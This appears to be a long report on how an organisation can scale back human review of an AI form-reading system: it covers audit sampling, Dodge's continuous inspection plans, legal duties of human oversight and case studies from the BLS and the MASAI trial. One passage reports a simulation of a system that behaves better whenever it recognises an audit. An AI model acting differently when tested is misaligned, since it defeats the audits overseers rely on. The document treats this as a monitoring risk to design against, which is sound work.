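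Airports already do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener immediately learns that the threat was artificial, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

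Such tests can show very low catch rates, even among experts. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that researchers had planted in a paper. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings.

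Planting errors is a much faster way to measure the catch rate than waiting for real ones. The system makes 100 errors in about 20,000 typed forms, or two and a half months of work, and the firm would have to recheck every form to find them. The firm can instead plant 100 errors in 100 forms. If clerks catch 80 of the planted errors, the lower confidence bound on their catch rate is about 72%.

The planted errors need to resemble the system's real ones, so the best source is a list of its past mistakes. They should also cover every important type of error. Becker and colleagues had people search for two rare letters and planted extra examples, giving feedback after each one. In one experiment, planting raised the share of rare letters people found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, when all the planted examples were of one letter, people became no better at finding the other.

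If the firm plants errors in 1% of typed forms to measure how many errors clerks catch, the clerks will see about three times as many errors as before and may become more alert. If they do, the measured catch rate will be higher than their catch rate in ordinary work, unless the firm keeps planting errors at the same rate.

Planted errors give little information about how often clerks change correct readings to wrong ones. The firm can measure this with a blind second review. After clerks have reviewed a random sample of forms, another clerk reads the same forms without seeing any earlier reading, and a senior clerk settles differences, as for the test set. The firm compares the result with both the original reading and the reviewed one, so it has to keep the original. If at least 598 forms had correct original readings and clerks changed none of those readings to wrong ones, the firm can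 be 95% confident that clerks do this to fewer than 0.5% of correct readings.

A log of corrections can't replace this second review, because it contains only the errors that somebody noticed. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) analysed such logs from three laboratory experiments run by a person and a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the logged errors made by the lower-level agents. These figures are hard to interpret as the person's catch rate, because other agents corrected many of the errors and nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

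The firm can find out how the system's answers influence its clerks by having them read some forms before they see the system's reading, then letting them change their answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested doctors this way in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Of the 70 doctors, 43 diagnosed written cases before seeing an AI model's analysis, and 27 saw the analysis first. The first group scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterwards. The second group scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%, and the AI alone scored 87%. After seeing the analysis, doctors improved their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

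The trial also shows that the system must not be given the person's answer. When doctors went first, the model received their diagnoses along with the case. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the model went first.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics planned a similar experiment for the people who assign codes to reports of workplace injuries. Kaplan's *Note to Reviewer* describes a design in which online workers would choose job titles for 24 invented cases. Some would see a computer's suggestions before choosing, some would see them afterwards and could change their answers, and a control group would see none.

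### What review provides besides accuracy

A comparison of accuracy leaves out some good reasons to keep people involved, such as accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as a safeguard that every legal regime it examines relies on. It argues that an organisation should be able to trace a system's actions back to a person who understood and could influence them. If a clerk approves each payment, a claimant who receives the wrong amount can at least find out who was responsible.

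Review can also give people a way to appeal, and the clerks' corrections provide new reference answers. An accuracy comparison doesn't account for the cost of each error, so it undervalues a clerk who stops one very large overpayment.

These benefits depend on reviewers reading what they approve and having the time and authority to overrule the system. A clerk who approves 1,000 typed forms without reading them provides a signature, but can't explain any of the decisions, and the approvals would be worthless as reference answers.

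The firm can provide some of these benefits without checking every form in advance. It can make a named manager responsible for the typed segment and let any claimant ask for a person to check their form. This second option helps only people who notice that something is wrong, so the firm would need to show claimants the values it read from their forms.

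## Reducing review in stages and restoring it when quality falls

Even after typed forms have passed their test and the firm knows how many errors its clerks catch, reducing review in steps is safer than stopping it all at once. Each step produces evidence for the next, and a mistake is easy to reverse while the clerks are still available.

### Four stages for one segment

The firm starts with parallel running. Clerks type every form as before, while the system reads the same forms and nobody uses its output. The clerks never see the system's readings, so their answers are independent, and a senior clerk only has to look at the forms where the two differ. Under full review, the system's readings go into the records once a clerk has checked them. Under partial review, clerks check the readings that the confidence score flags and a random sample of the rest. At the audit-only stage, they check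 only the audit sample.

A segment leaves a stage by meeting the entry condition of the next one, or by going back.

| Stage | Entry condition | What sends the segment back | Who approves entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | The settings are final, and the system has passed its tests for failures that may never happen | A prohibited failure on a live form | Project manager |
| Full review | A trial shows that correcting the readings takes less time than typing the forms | A prohibited failure, or corrections that take longer than typing | Head of claims |
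| Partial review | The lower confidence bound for readings above the threshold reaches 98%, and the firm has measured its clerks' catch rate | An alarm from the random sample, or a change in the system or the forms | Head of claims, advised by someone outside the development team |
| Audit only | The lower confidence bound for the whole segment reaches 98%, after three months of partial review without an alarm | An alarm or a change, or an approval more than a year old | Head of claims and the compliance officer |

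The time limit in the last row follows a proposal by deVadoss, who ties each approval to one frozen version of a system and sets a date when the approval expires. If nobody renews it, full checking resumes.

Handwritten forms stay under full review. Scanned forms can move to partial review because readings above the threshold are 99.25% accurate, although the segment as a whole is 97% accurate. Typed forms qualify for the audit-only stage, but the firm may prefer partial review. Checking the 400 flagged typed forms costs £320 a month and prevents about 20 errors that would cost £1,000, so partial review saves money as long as the confidence score works.

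Only the people named in the table can approve less checking, but any supervisor can restore it immediately. Restoring checks is deliberately easier because a month of unnecessary checking on typed forms costs the firm £4,800, while an unnoticed rise in their error rate from 0.5% to 3% would cost it about £10,000 a month.

### Cases that stay under full review

Some cases stay under full review, however well the system scores. An audit finds errors after they happen, so it is useful only if the firm can still correct them. The firm can correct most wrong payments, but it can't take back a medical file that went to the wrong claimant, so a person should approve every disclosure of a medical file beforehand.

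Very costly errors are another reason. Large claims have a floor of 99.8%, so even the smallest test takes 1,497 forms without an error. Most firms will never collect that many, and checking a large claim costs little compared with its value. Decisions in which the law gives people a right to human involvement also belong on the list, and the last part of this section covers them.

*MIL-C-50527 (MU)*, a US specification for ammunition, makes a similar distinction. It requires inspectors to examine every item for critical defects but allows a manufacturer to check a changing sample for lesser defects if the government approves.

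### Dodge's rule for a production line

During partial review, the firm needs a rule for how much to check and when to go back. Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published one for factories in 1943. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets it out in two steps:

1. Check every item until i items in a row are correct.
2. Then check only a random fraction f of the items. At the first error, return to step 1.

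The share of items that people check depends on the error rate p. The average number of items in a spell of full checking is

u = (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) / (p × (1 − p)ⁱ)

and the average number that pass by during a spell of sampling is

v = 1 / (f × p)

People check all of the first group and a fraction f of the second, so the average share checked is

F = (u + f × v) / (u + v) = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁱ)

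The claims firm could set i at 149, the number of error-free forms that supports a floor of 98%. To choose f, Dodge asked how likely the sampling was to miss a sudden fall in quality. Suppose the firm wants a 95% chance of finding at least one error within 1,000 forms after the error rate jumps to 3%. The chance of finding none is (1 − 0.03 × f)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 10%.

With these two settings, and with each segment following the rule separately, the results are:

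| Segment | Error rate | Forms in an average spell of full checking | Forms in an average spell of sampling | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0.5% | 222 | 2,000 | 19% |
| Scanned | 3% | 3,085 | 333 | 91% |
| Handwritten | 20% | Practically endless | 50 | Practically 100% |

The rule directs most of the checking to the weak segments even if nobody knows beforehand which ones they are. The formulas describe long runs, but in simulations by Mayureesawan they were very good approximations for production lines of at least 2,000 items, about a week's supply of typed forms.

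If clerks catch and correct every error they see, the error rate after checking is p × (1 − F), or 0.41% for typed forms and 0.26% for scanned ones. As long as the system's own error rate is constant, the rate after checking can't exceed 0.73%, because more errors lead to more checking. Dodge's plan appealed to factories because it capped the average share of faulty goods without anyone having to know how good the production line was.

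The cap applies to checked and unchecked forms together, and the unchecked forms are as inaccurate as ever. Scanned forms would qualify for sampling about once every two months, and each time about 300 would go out unchecked with 3% errors. A segment with a true accuracy of exactly 98% has only a 5% chance of passing a single test of 149 forms, but it would reach 149 correct forms in a row after about 965 forms on average. Waiting for a clean run therefore amounts to retesting until the system passes. The firm should apply Dodge's rule only to outputs that have already passed a proper test, to restore review quickly.

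### What happens when clerks miss errors

Dodge's formulas assume that inspectors catch every fault. If they miss some, the measured error rate is lower than the real one, and the firm reduces checking too soon. To allow for this, the firm can multiply p in the formula for F by the share of faults that inspectors catch. The effect is large for scanned forms.

| Share of errors that clerks catch | Scanned forms checked | Error rate after checking |
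|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | 0.26% |
| 80% | 81% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.5% |

Careless checking therefore leads to less review. Clerks who approved every form without reading it would record no errors in their first 149 forms, and the firm would then check only one form in ten, just as carelessly.

False alarms, by contrast, increase the amount of checking. If clerks catch 80% of the errors on typed forms but also reject 0.5% of the correct readings, the rule has them check about 30% of typed forms, compared with 17% if they raised no false alarms. A second clerk should confirm any error that would return a whole segment to full checking.

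Industrial standards account for inspectors who miss defects. The *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* includes instructions for "ineffective screening", in which a second inspector finds a defect that the first one passed. The claims firm can use planted errors and blind second readings to check whether its own reviewers miss errors.

### When the error rate does not stay constant

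The formulas also require statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant chance of a defect, with each item independent of the others. Claim forms may violate both conditions, because a broker's faulty scanner can spoil fifty forms in a row.

Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the average error rate without this assumption, but at a different level. The limit is

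(1/f − 1) / (1/f + i)

With the firm's settings, this limit is 9 / 159, or 5.7%, compared with 0.73% under a constant error rate. It applies when the system is perfect during full checking and wrong on every form during sampling. Clerks who check one form in ten would then let nine errors through, on average, before finding one. They would next check 149 correct forms, and the cycle would repeat. Hryniewicz reports a comparison of this case to an "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. Real errors are unlikely to follow this pattern, but a firm that wanted even this limit to be 2% would have to raise i to 440.

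Under Dodge's version of the rule, typed forms would return to full checking three or four times a month, each time because of a single error of the kind that the firm expects anyway. In 1951, Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed a rule for less extreme conditions, in which inspectors return to full checking only if they find another error within the next k sampled items. If k is also 149, clerks would check 13% of typed forms instead of 19%, and full checking would resume little more than once a month. Weaker segments would get less protection, because the share of scanned forms checked would fall from 91% to 84%.

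Another version reduces checking in several steps. After one clean run, inspectors might check a third of the items, and after another, a ninth. An error moves them back one step, or all the way to full checking in a stricter variant. In one plan by Derman and colleagues, inspectors who find a faulty item in the sample also go back and check the rest of the block it came from. For the claims firm, that would mean checking the other nine forms in a block of ten, which makes sense if errors tend to come from the same scanner or customer.

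The US Census Bureau waited longer before changing how much data entry it checked. *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control* (Girshick, 1954) describes how the bureau checked the work of operators who punched foreign trade data into cards. Checkers began with one card in 20 and continued until they had found 16 faulty ones. If they had to check 400 cards or more, they moved to one card in 50. If they found 16 sooner, they checked the next 2,000 cards in full and then went back to one in 20. The plan limited the average error rate after checking to 3.8%, although the rate before checking almost never exceeded 2%.

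A single card with a chance error does not trigger this rule, and the rule adjusts to each operator's work. But it gives no result until checkers have found 16 errors. At an error rate of 0.5% and a sample of one in 50, that takes about 160,000 items, or 20 months of the firm's typed forms. Girshick warns that very light sampling may not show a fall in quality quickly enough. He also notes that full inspection of large quantities usually becomes careless, so he did not treat it as a guarantee of perfect work.

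### Skipping whole batches

*Skip-lot sampling* applies Dodge's idea to batches. Dodge introduced it in 1955 to reduce the inspection of goods with a good record (Perry, *Skip-Lot Sampling*, 1990). In the common version, inspectors test a sample from every batch until i batches in a row have passed. They then test each batch with probability f, and return to testing every batch when one fails. The claims firm could treat each day's forms from one broker as a batch.

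The danger is that nobody looks at a skipped batch. Boarnet and Powell (2025), in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, simulated the method for an ammunition factory. Six batches in a row had to pass before skipping began, and one batch in ten was tested after that.

| Quality of the batches | Tests saved | Bad batches accepted when testing every batch | Bad batches accepted with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
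| Stable and good | 87% | None occurred | None occurred |
| Erratic, without a trend | 70% | 30% | 80% |
| Erratic, with a trend | 37% | 16% | 20% |

Skipping tests works when the quality of one batch is a good guide to the next, but a run of good batches is almost no guide when quality varies randomly. Boarnet and Powell propose a version that gives old results less weight and raises the chance of a test after each skipped batch. At its strictest setting, it accepted fewer bad batches (16.7%) when quality followed a trend, but it still accepted 71% of them when quality was erratic. They advise against any skipping if accepting slightly more bad batches could seriously harm users.

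For the claims firm, checking a few forms from every broker every day is safer than checking all the forms from a few brokers, and costs the same.

### Outputs without a known result

Once the firm accepts some readings unchecked, it no longer learns whether they were right. Chatrath and colleagues point out that an organisation generally does not know whether an agent's work succeeded when it decides whether to accept it. The cases that people still review are no substitute for checking the accepted ones, because the routing rule selects cases for review that differ from those it accepts.

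A manager who judged the system by the clerks' corrections alone would think it far worse than it is. In the firm's earlier routing example, 14% of the flagged forms had errors, compared with 0.49% of the accepted ones.

The opposite mistake, missing a real drop in quality, does more damage. Suppose an insurance broker redesigns its form and swaps the positions of two dates. The system reads both dates with high confidence but enters them in the wrong fields. None of these forms reaches a clerk, so the clerks' corrections look the same as before.

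A random sample of accepted forms fills this gap. Suppose clerks check all 300 flagged scanned forms and find 36 errors, and also check 120 of the 1,200 accepted ones and find one error. Each sampled form stands for ten accepted forms, so the estimate for the whole segment is

36 + 10 × 1 = 46 errors in 1,500 forms, or 3.1%

This estimate is close to the true rate of 3%, but it depends heavily on that single error. It would have been 2.4% with no errors in the sample and 3.7% with two.

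Software may report accuracy for only part of the work. Hyperscience's *Accuracy*, a help page for a product that reads forms, explains that "machine accuracy" covers confident outputs that people sampled for quality checks and agreed on. This is a sensible measure of unchecked work, but a buyer who mistook it for overall accuracy would overrate the system. Hyperscience also measures the accuracy of the people who key in data, and the claims firm needs that measurement too.

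The firm should draw the sample from live forms after the system has read them, so that nothing about a sampled form can affect the reading. This matters for agents that may recognise a test. deVadoss simulated a system that failed on 6% of ordinary tasks, above a limit of 5%, but had 60% fewer failures whenever it recognised a test. The system passed the audit 74% of the time if it recognised every test, but 0.2% of the time when the auditor picked live tasks and the system could not tell which.

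### How long a fall in quality goes unnoticed

Suppose the firm relies on an audit sample alone for typed forms and checks 160 of them a month, or 2%. It can expect 0.8 errors in the sample at the usual error rate of 0.5%, and 4.8 if the rate rises to 3%. The firm might decide to treat three or more errors in a month as a warning that quality has fallen.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 160 forms | Chance of an alarm in a month |
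|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.8 | 5% |
| 1% | 1.6 | 22% |
| 2% | 3.2 | 62% |
| 3% | 4.8 | 86% |

The firm would have a false alarm about once every 21 months. It would usually notice a rise in the error rate to 3% within a month, although by then about 240 wrong readings would have gone out. A rise to 1% could easily go unnoticed for four or five months, but at that rate checking every form would still cost more than it saved.

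These figures hold only if the audit finds every error in the sample. If a single clerk does the audit and catches 80% of errors, the chance of noticing within a month that the error rate has risen to 3% drops from 86% to 74%. Two independent readings of each form would cost about £256 a month instead of £128, and the extra £128 is worth paying.

The number of audited forms matters more than their share of the total. A 2% sample would include only 30 scanned forms a month. Even at a 3% error rate, the firm would expect less than one error among them. To watch scanned forms as closely as typed ones, the firm has to audit 160 scanned forms too, which is 11% of them.

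Separate monthly counts lose some information because errors at the end of one month are never added to those at the start of the next. Hryniewicz describes a remedy that Beattie published in 1962. After each sample, the inspector adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, but never lets the total fall below zero. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a set level. With an allowance of half an error a week and an alarm level of two, one error a week for four weeks would trigger the alarm, even if those weeks spanned two months.

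Even continuous monitoring can be slow to detect moderate changes. In another simulation by deVadoss, a monitor received the result of every case. When the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm after 55 cases on average. When the rate rose to 8%, it raised an alarm within 1,000 cases in only 45% of runs. A firm that audits 2% of its forms would have to process 2,750 forms to collect 55 results.

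After an alarm, the firm should resume checking new forms and also recheck those processed since accuracy began to fall, because wrong readings have already gone out. If the error rate has been 3% for a month, rechecking that month's 8,000 typed forms costs £6,400 and finds about 192 errors, worth £9,600 if the firm can correct the payments. The firm can start by looking at the source or date of the errors in the sample, which may narrow the search to one broker.

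Restoring review can also cost more than it saves. deVadoss shows that a report that counts only the AI system's failures will always make withdrawing the system look good, because it leaves out the cost of the people who take over. At the claims firm, full checking saves more than it costs only when the error rate is above 2%. After an alarm, the firm has reason to restore checking while it investigates, but it can reduce checking again if the error rate turns out to be 1%.

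### How lawyers test the discarded pile

In a US lawsuit, each side may have to hand over relevant documents from a collection of millions. Software predicts which documents are relevant, and people never read most of the rest. Lawyers check what the software missed with an *elusion test*, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents.

Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics*, a help page for document-review software, gives the formula:

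elusion rate = relevant documents in the discarded pile / all documents in the discarded pile

Suppose the software discards 90,000 of 100,000 documents, and the sample puts the elusion rate at 1%. About 900 relevant documents remain in the discard pile. If the lawyers found 8,100 relevant documents among the other 10,000, the review found about 90% of all the relevant documents. If they found only 600, it found about 40%. The elusion rate is the same in both cases, so lawyers also need to know the *recall*, which is the share of all relevant documents that the review found.

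The claims firm can do the same calculation. Its accepted forms correspond to the discarded pile, and 0.49% of them contain errors. But those 44 errors are 24% of the 185 that the system made, and no clerk sees them.

Relativity calculates its statistics assuming the human decisions are correct, and it advises customers to check separately that reviewers are consistent. If a reviewer overlooks relevant documents in the sample, the elusion rate comes out too low.

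US courts have accepted the elusion test without settling how low the rate has to be. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, who include several Relativity employees, cite a 2018 ruling, in a case between the city of Rockford and the drug maker Mallinckrodt, that described the test's value for checking whether a party had produced enough documents. They also cite a 2024 order in litigation against Uber that required disclosure of recall but set no minimum. They find that federal courts have rarely said what counts as success. A party relying on an elusion test therefore has to choose a limit and defend it, much as the claims firm does with its floor.

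### What reopens the decision

An audit detects a fall after it has begun. Some events should reopen the decision before any error appears. The US military's *MIL-STD-1916* orders a return to full inspection if an inspector finds a single defect during sampling. It does the same if the items are no longer all of one configuration and made under stable conditions, or if production stops for more than three operating days. An AI system needs a similar list:

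- The supplier changes the model, or the firm changes its instructions, its software or the confidence threshold.
- The inputs change, for instance because a broker buys new scanners or redesigns a form.
- A new kind of case arrives, such as claims in a language that was not in the test.
- An incident shows that the system can fail in a way nobody had tested for.

Small changes also require a new test. A new sentence in the instructions may alter how the system reads dates, and nobody can predict by how much. The firm also needs a contract that requires the supplier to report every change, because otherwise the model can change without the firm knowing that a new test is due.

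Chatrath and colleagues recalculate from existing records if only the target, the costs or the assumptions about reviewers have changed. If the scoring rules have changed, they rescore saved outputs, provided the records contain everything the new rules need. If the system itself or the kind of work has changed, they run the system again.

Frequent upgrades can make retesting expensive. Suppose the claims firm's supplier released four new models in seven weeks. Reference answers for new tests on typed and scanned forms cost about £1,700 per model, so four rounds would cost about £6,800. That is most of the roughly £8,700 the firm saves over the same period by reducing review on both segments. The firm would do better to stay with a version that has passed until the supplier withdraws it or a new one is expected to be clearly better.

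The audit sample can reduce the work of retesting. In two months, it supplies 320 typed forms with reference answers, enough for the 313-form test that allows two errors. As with any qualification set, a firm can use these forms to accept or reject only one new version, so this approach works for a firm that upgrades a few times a year.

Restoring review also requires staff. MIL-STD-1916 allows continuous sampling only where there is "ample space, equipment, and manpower" for full inspection when necessary. If a check takes three minutes, checking all 8,000 typed forms takes 400 hours a month, the work of roughly two and a half full-time clerks. A firm that has dismissed those clerks can't realistically restore full review unless it trains staff in other departments to step in, or agrees with customers beforehand that payments will slow down during an alarm. The stand-in staff also need regular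 practice, which they can get by working on the audit.

### When the law requires a person

Even a segment that passes every test may contain decisions that the law does not let an organisation leave to a machine.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

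Neither article requires a person to check every output. The Act comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other high-risk uses, oversight has to suit the risk, so checking a random sample and having a way to stop the system might be enough in some cases. deVadoss objects that the Act's assessment of a system before sale includes neither a level of confidence in the result nor a period for which it remains valid. An organisation has to add both itself.

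The Act's high-risk list includes systems that price life and health insurance and systems that help public authorities decide who receives benefits. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, so a system that only copies values from claim forms probably isn't high-risk.

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. It gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to introduce minimum safeguards for such systems, including testing before use, continued monitoring, suitable human oversight, and a way for people to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Each agency decides how much human oversight is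 suitable, and the memorandum does not bind private firms.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further for individual decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

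A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a clerk signs it. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that oversight must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but for most of them the court found no evidence that the staff's involvement had been more than symbolic.

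Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions and that it only supplied a score. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a system whose output a clerk almost always follows, even though the clerk makes the final decision.

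The UK has replaced Article 22 with looser rules in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules allow more automated decisions, provided people can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. They keep tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health details. They count a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

Checking an audit sample does not satisfy any of these rules for the forms outside the sample. If clerks check 2% of typed forms, no person has been involved in the other 98%, however accurate the readings are on average. A UK insurer could let software pay an undisputed claim in full without anyone checking its reading of the form, since the claimant has little to object to. A person should make any decision to refuse a claim or reduce a payment, especially when the form contains medical details.

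## What happened when organisations reduced review

Most of the public evidence on reducing human review comes from government and medicine. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has published ten years of figures on the work it moved from people to a program. The figures cover two occasions when people took back some of that work.

### Coding injury reports in the United States

Every year the bureau collects short descriptions of workplace injuries from employers. In one example, a nurse strained a muscle trying to catch a patient who slipped while the nurse was helping them into a wheelchair. Each description needs six codes: the worker's occupation (registered nurse), the nature of the injury (strain), the part of the body (lower back), the event (overexertion in catching), the source (the patient) and any secondary source.

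In *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives*, Alexander Measure estimates that the first round of coding about 300,000 reports took 25,000 hours of work a year. Staff had to choose from about 800 occupation codes and 1,400 source codes. Simple rules were of little use. For example, more than 80% of the 10,325 janitors and cleaners in the 2011 reports had job titles that contained neither "janitor" nor "cleaner".

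To test a program, the bureau first needed reference answers. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the bureau drew 1,000 cases at random from 2011 and hid the original codes. Three experts from different regions coded each case independently, and experts in the national office settled the differences. On average, two experts agreed only 70.4% of the time. Some cases have no clear answer, such as the job title "firefighter/paramedic", which fits two occupation codes.

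The bureau could then score its own staff's original codes against the same answers. These codes had already been through automatic checks and review at state and national level.

| Field | Staff | First program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
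| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | Not covered | 85.0% |

None of these figures would meet the claims firm's 98% floor. But if the bureau had insisted on 98%, it would have kept relying on its staff, who were less accurate and coded only about half of the events correctly. Comparing the program with the people it replaces makes more sense for statistics than for payments, because one miscoded injury barely changes a national total, but a misread amount can leave a claimant underpaid.

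The accuracy figures also depend on how many digits of the code must match. The first two digits give the broad category, and the neural network got those right for 86.7% of events, compared with 82.1% for staff. Many of the wrong codes were therefore closely related to the right ones.

### How the bureau handed over the work

According to *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024), the bureau at first used the program only to review codes that people had assigned. From 2014 it let the program assign codes itself, but only when the code's estimated probability was above a threshold.

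Measure's presentation *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* explains how to find that threshold. For every threshold from 0 to 100%, the bureau combined the program's codes above it with the staff's codes below it. It scored each combination against the experts' answers and looked for the threshold with the best overall result.

This search measures R, the combined reliability of people and program, using the codes staff actually gave to the difficult cases, whereas the READY study had to assume how often reviewers would succeed.

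The bureau expanded automatic coding one or two fields at a time, as its table *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows. The last column here is the simple average of the six fields.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Source | Secondary source | Event | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2015 | 60% | 42% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
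| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 0% | 14% | 42% |
| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 51% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 74% | 0% | 59% | 68% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 91% | 73% | 85% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 66% | 66% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 94% | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 81% | 81% |

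Event and source, the two fields on which the first program was least accurate, joined two years after occupation. The largest increases for nature and part of body after 2016 came in 2018, when the bureau switched to neural networks. (Measure's 2017 paper gives the 2015 figures for nature and part the other way round.)

These percentages measure coverage, not the accuracy of the automatic codes. The accuracy figures come from 2011 reports and from models that the bureau has since replaced. Measure advised dealing with surprises by moving slowly, keeping people involved, and holding back a sample of cases for continual reassessment, much like the claims firm's audit sample.

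### Two returns to manual coding

The first reversal came in survey year 2020, when people coded every report that mentioned "covid" or "corona", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*. The average share coded automatically fell from 85% to 66%. The bureau then added these cases to the training data, and the share rose to about 92% for 2021 and 2022.

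A confidence threshold might not have been enough here, because a model trained before the pandemic could have assigned a high probability to a wrong code. The keyword rule didn't depend on the model, but it would have missed reports that misspelled both words, and Measure notes that misspellings are common in these reports.

The second reversal came in 2023, when the bureau adopted a new version of its injury classification. It converted the old training data to the new codes, but some cases had no clear equivalent. The share of codes assigned automatically fell from about 92% to 81%. With at least 200,000 reports a year and six codes for each, that is about 130,000 more codes a year for people to assign.

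The breakdown by field supports the bureau's explanation. Automatic coding fell for all five injury fields, including a drop from 95% to 72% for the nature of the injury. It rose from 83% to 89% for occupation, which has a separate classification. Measure had warned in 2017 that new classifications might require a return to manual coding until there was enough new training data.

In both years, the bureau was responding to a change it knew about, so these cases don't show whether its held-back sample would have caught an unexpected fall in accuracy.

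### Rare codes

Accuracy gives most weight to common codes. Measure therefore also reports the *macro-F1 score*, which gives every code equal weight. For each code, the calculation is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of cases given this code that belong to it, and recall is the share of cases belonging to the code that received it. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all codes, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

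| Field | Network's accuracy | Network's macro-F1 | Staff's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 78.6% | 56.0 | 46.4 |
| Nature of injury | 91.1% | 54.0 | 38.2 |
| Part of body | 91.9% | 73.4 | 62.0 |
| Event | 69.8% | 44.4 | 32.2 |
| Source | 75.8% | 52.4 | 40.7 |
| Secondary source | 85.0% | 26.2 | 18.2 |

The gap is widest for the secondary source field. Most injuries don't have a secondary source, so a program can achieve high accuracy by answering "none" most of the time. Staff had lower macro-F1 scores than the network on every field, so giving the rare codes back to staff might not have helped.

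Macro-F1 is also a rough measure with so many codes. Most of the 800 occupation codes can appear only once or twice in 1,000 cases, if at all, so a single error can take a code's score from 100 to 0.

The bureau therefore extended automatic coding by field without proving its accuracy for each code. That proof would be very expensive, because showing even 95% accuracy for one code takes at least 59 cases without an error. The 800 occupation codes would need at least 47,200 expert-coded cases, and far more if the bureau drew them at random.

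Sending rare codes to people only partly solves the problem, because a case reaches them only if the program gives it a rare code. If the program codes an unusual injury as an ordinary strain, the report goes through unreviewed with thousands of real strains. Checking every rare code the program assigns would find cases that were wrongly given one, but finding the rare cases it missed requires checking a random sample of the common codes.

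### Breast screening in Sweden

Radiologists in Sweden normally read every screening mammogram twice. The MASAI trial tested whether one reading would be enough for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with the help of an AI system called Transpara.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues set out the routing rule in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. If Transpara failed to produce a score, the examination had the standard double reading. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

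The researchers set two conditions in advance. Once the trial reached 80,000 women, they could stop it if AI-supported reading found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual 5. At the end, the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings, had to be no more than 20% higher than with double reading.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
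| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

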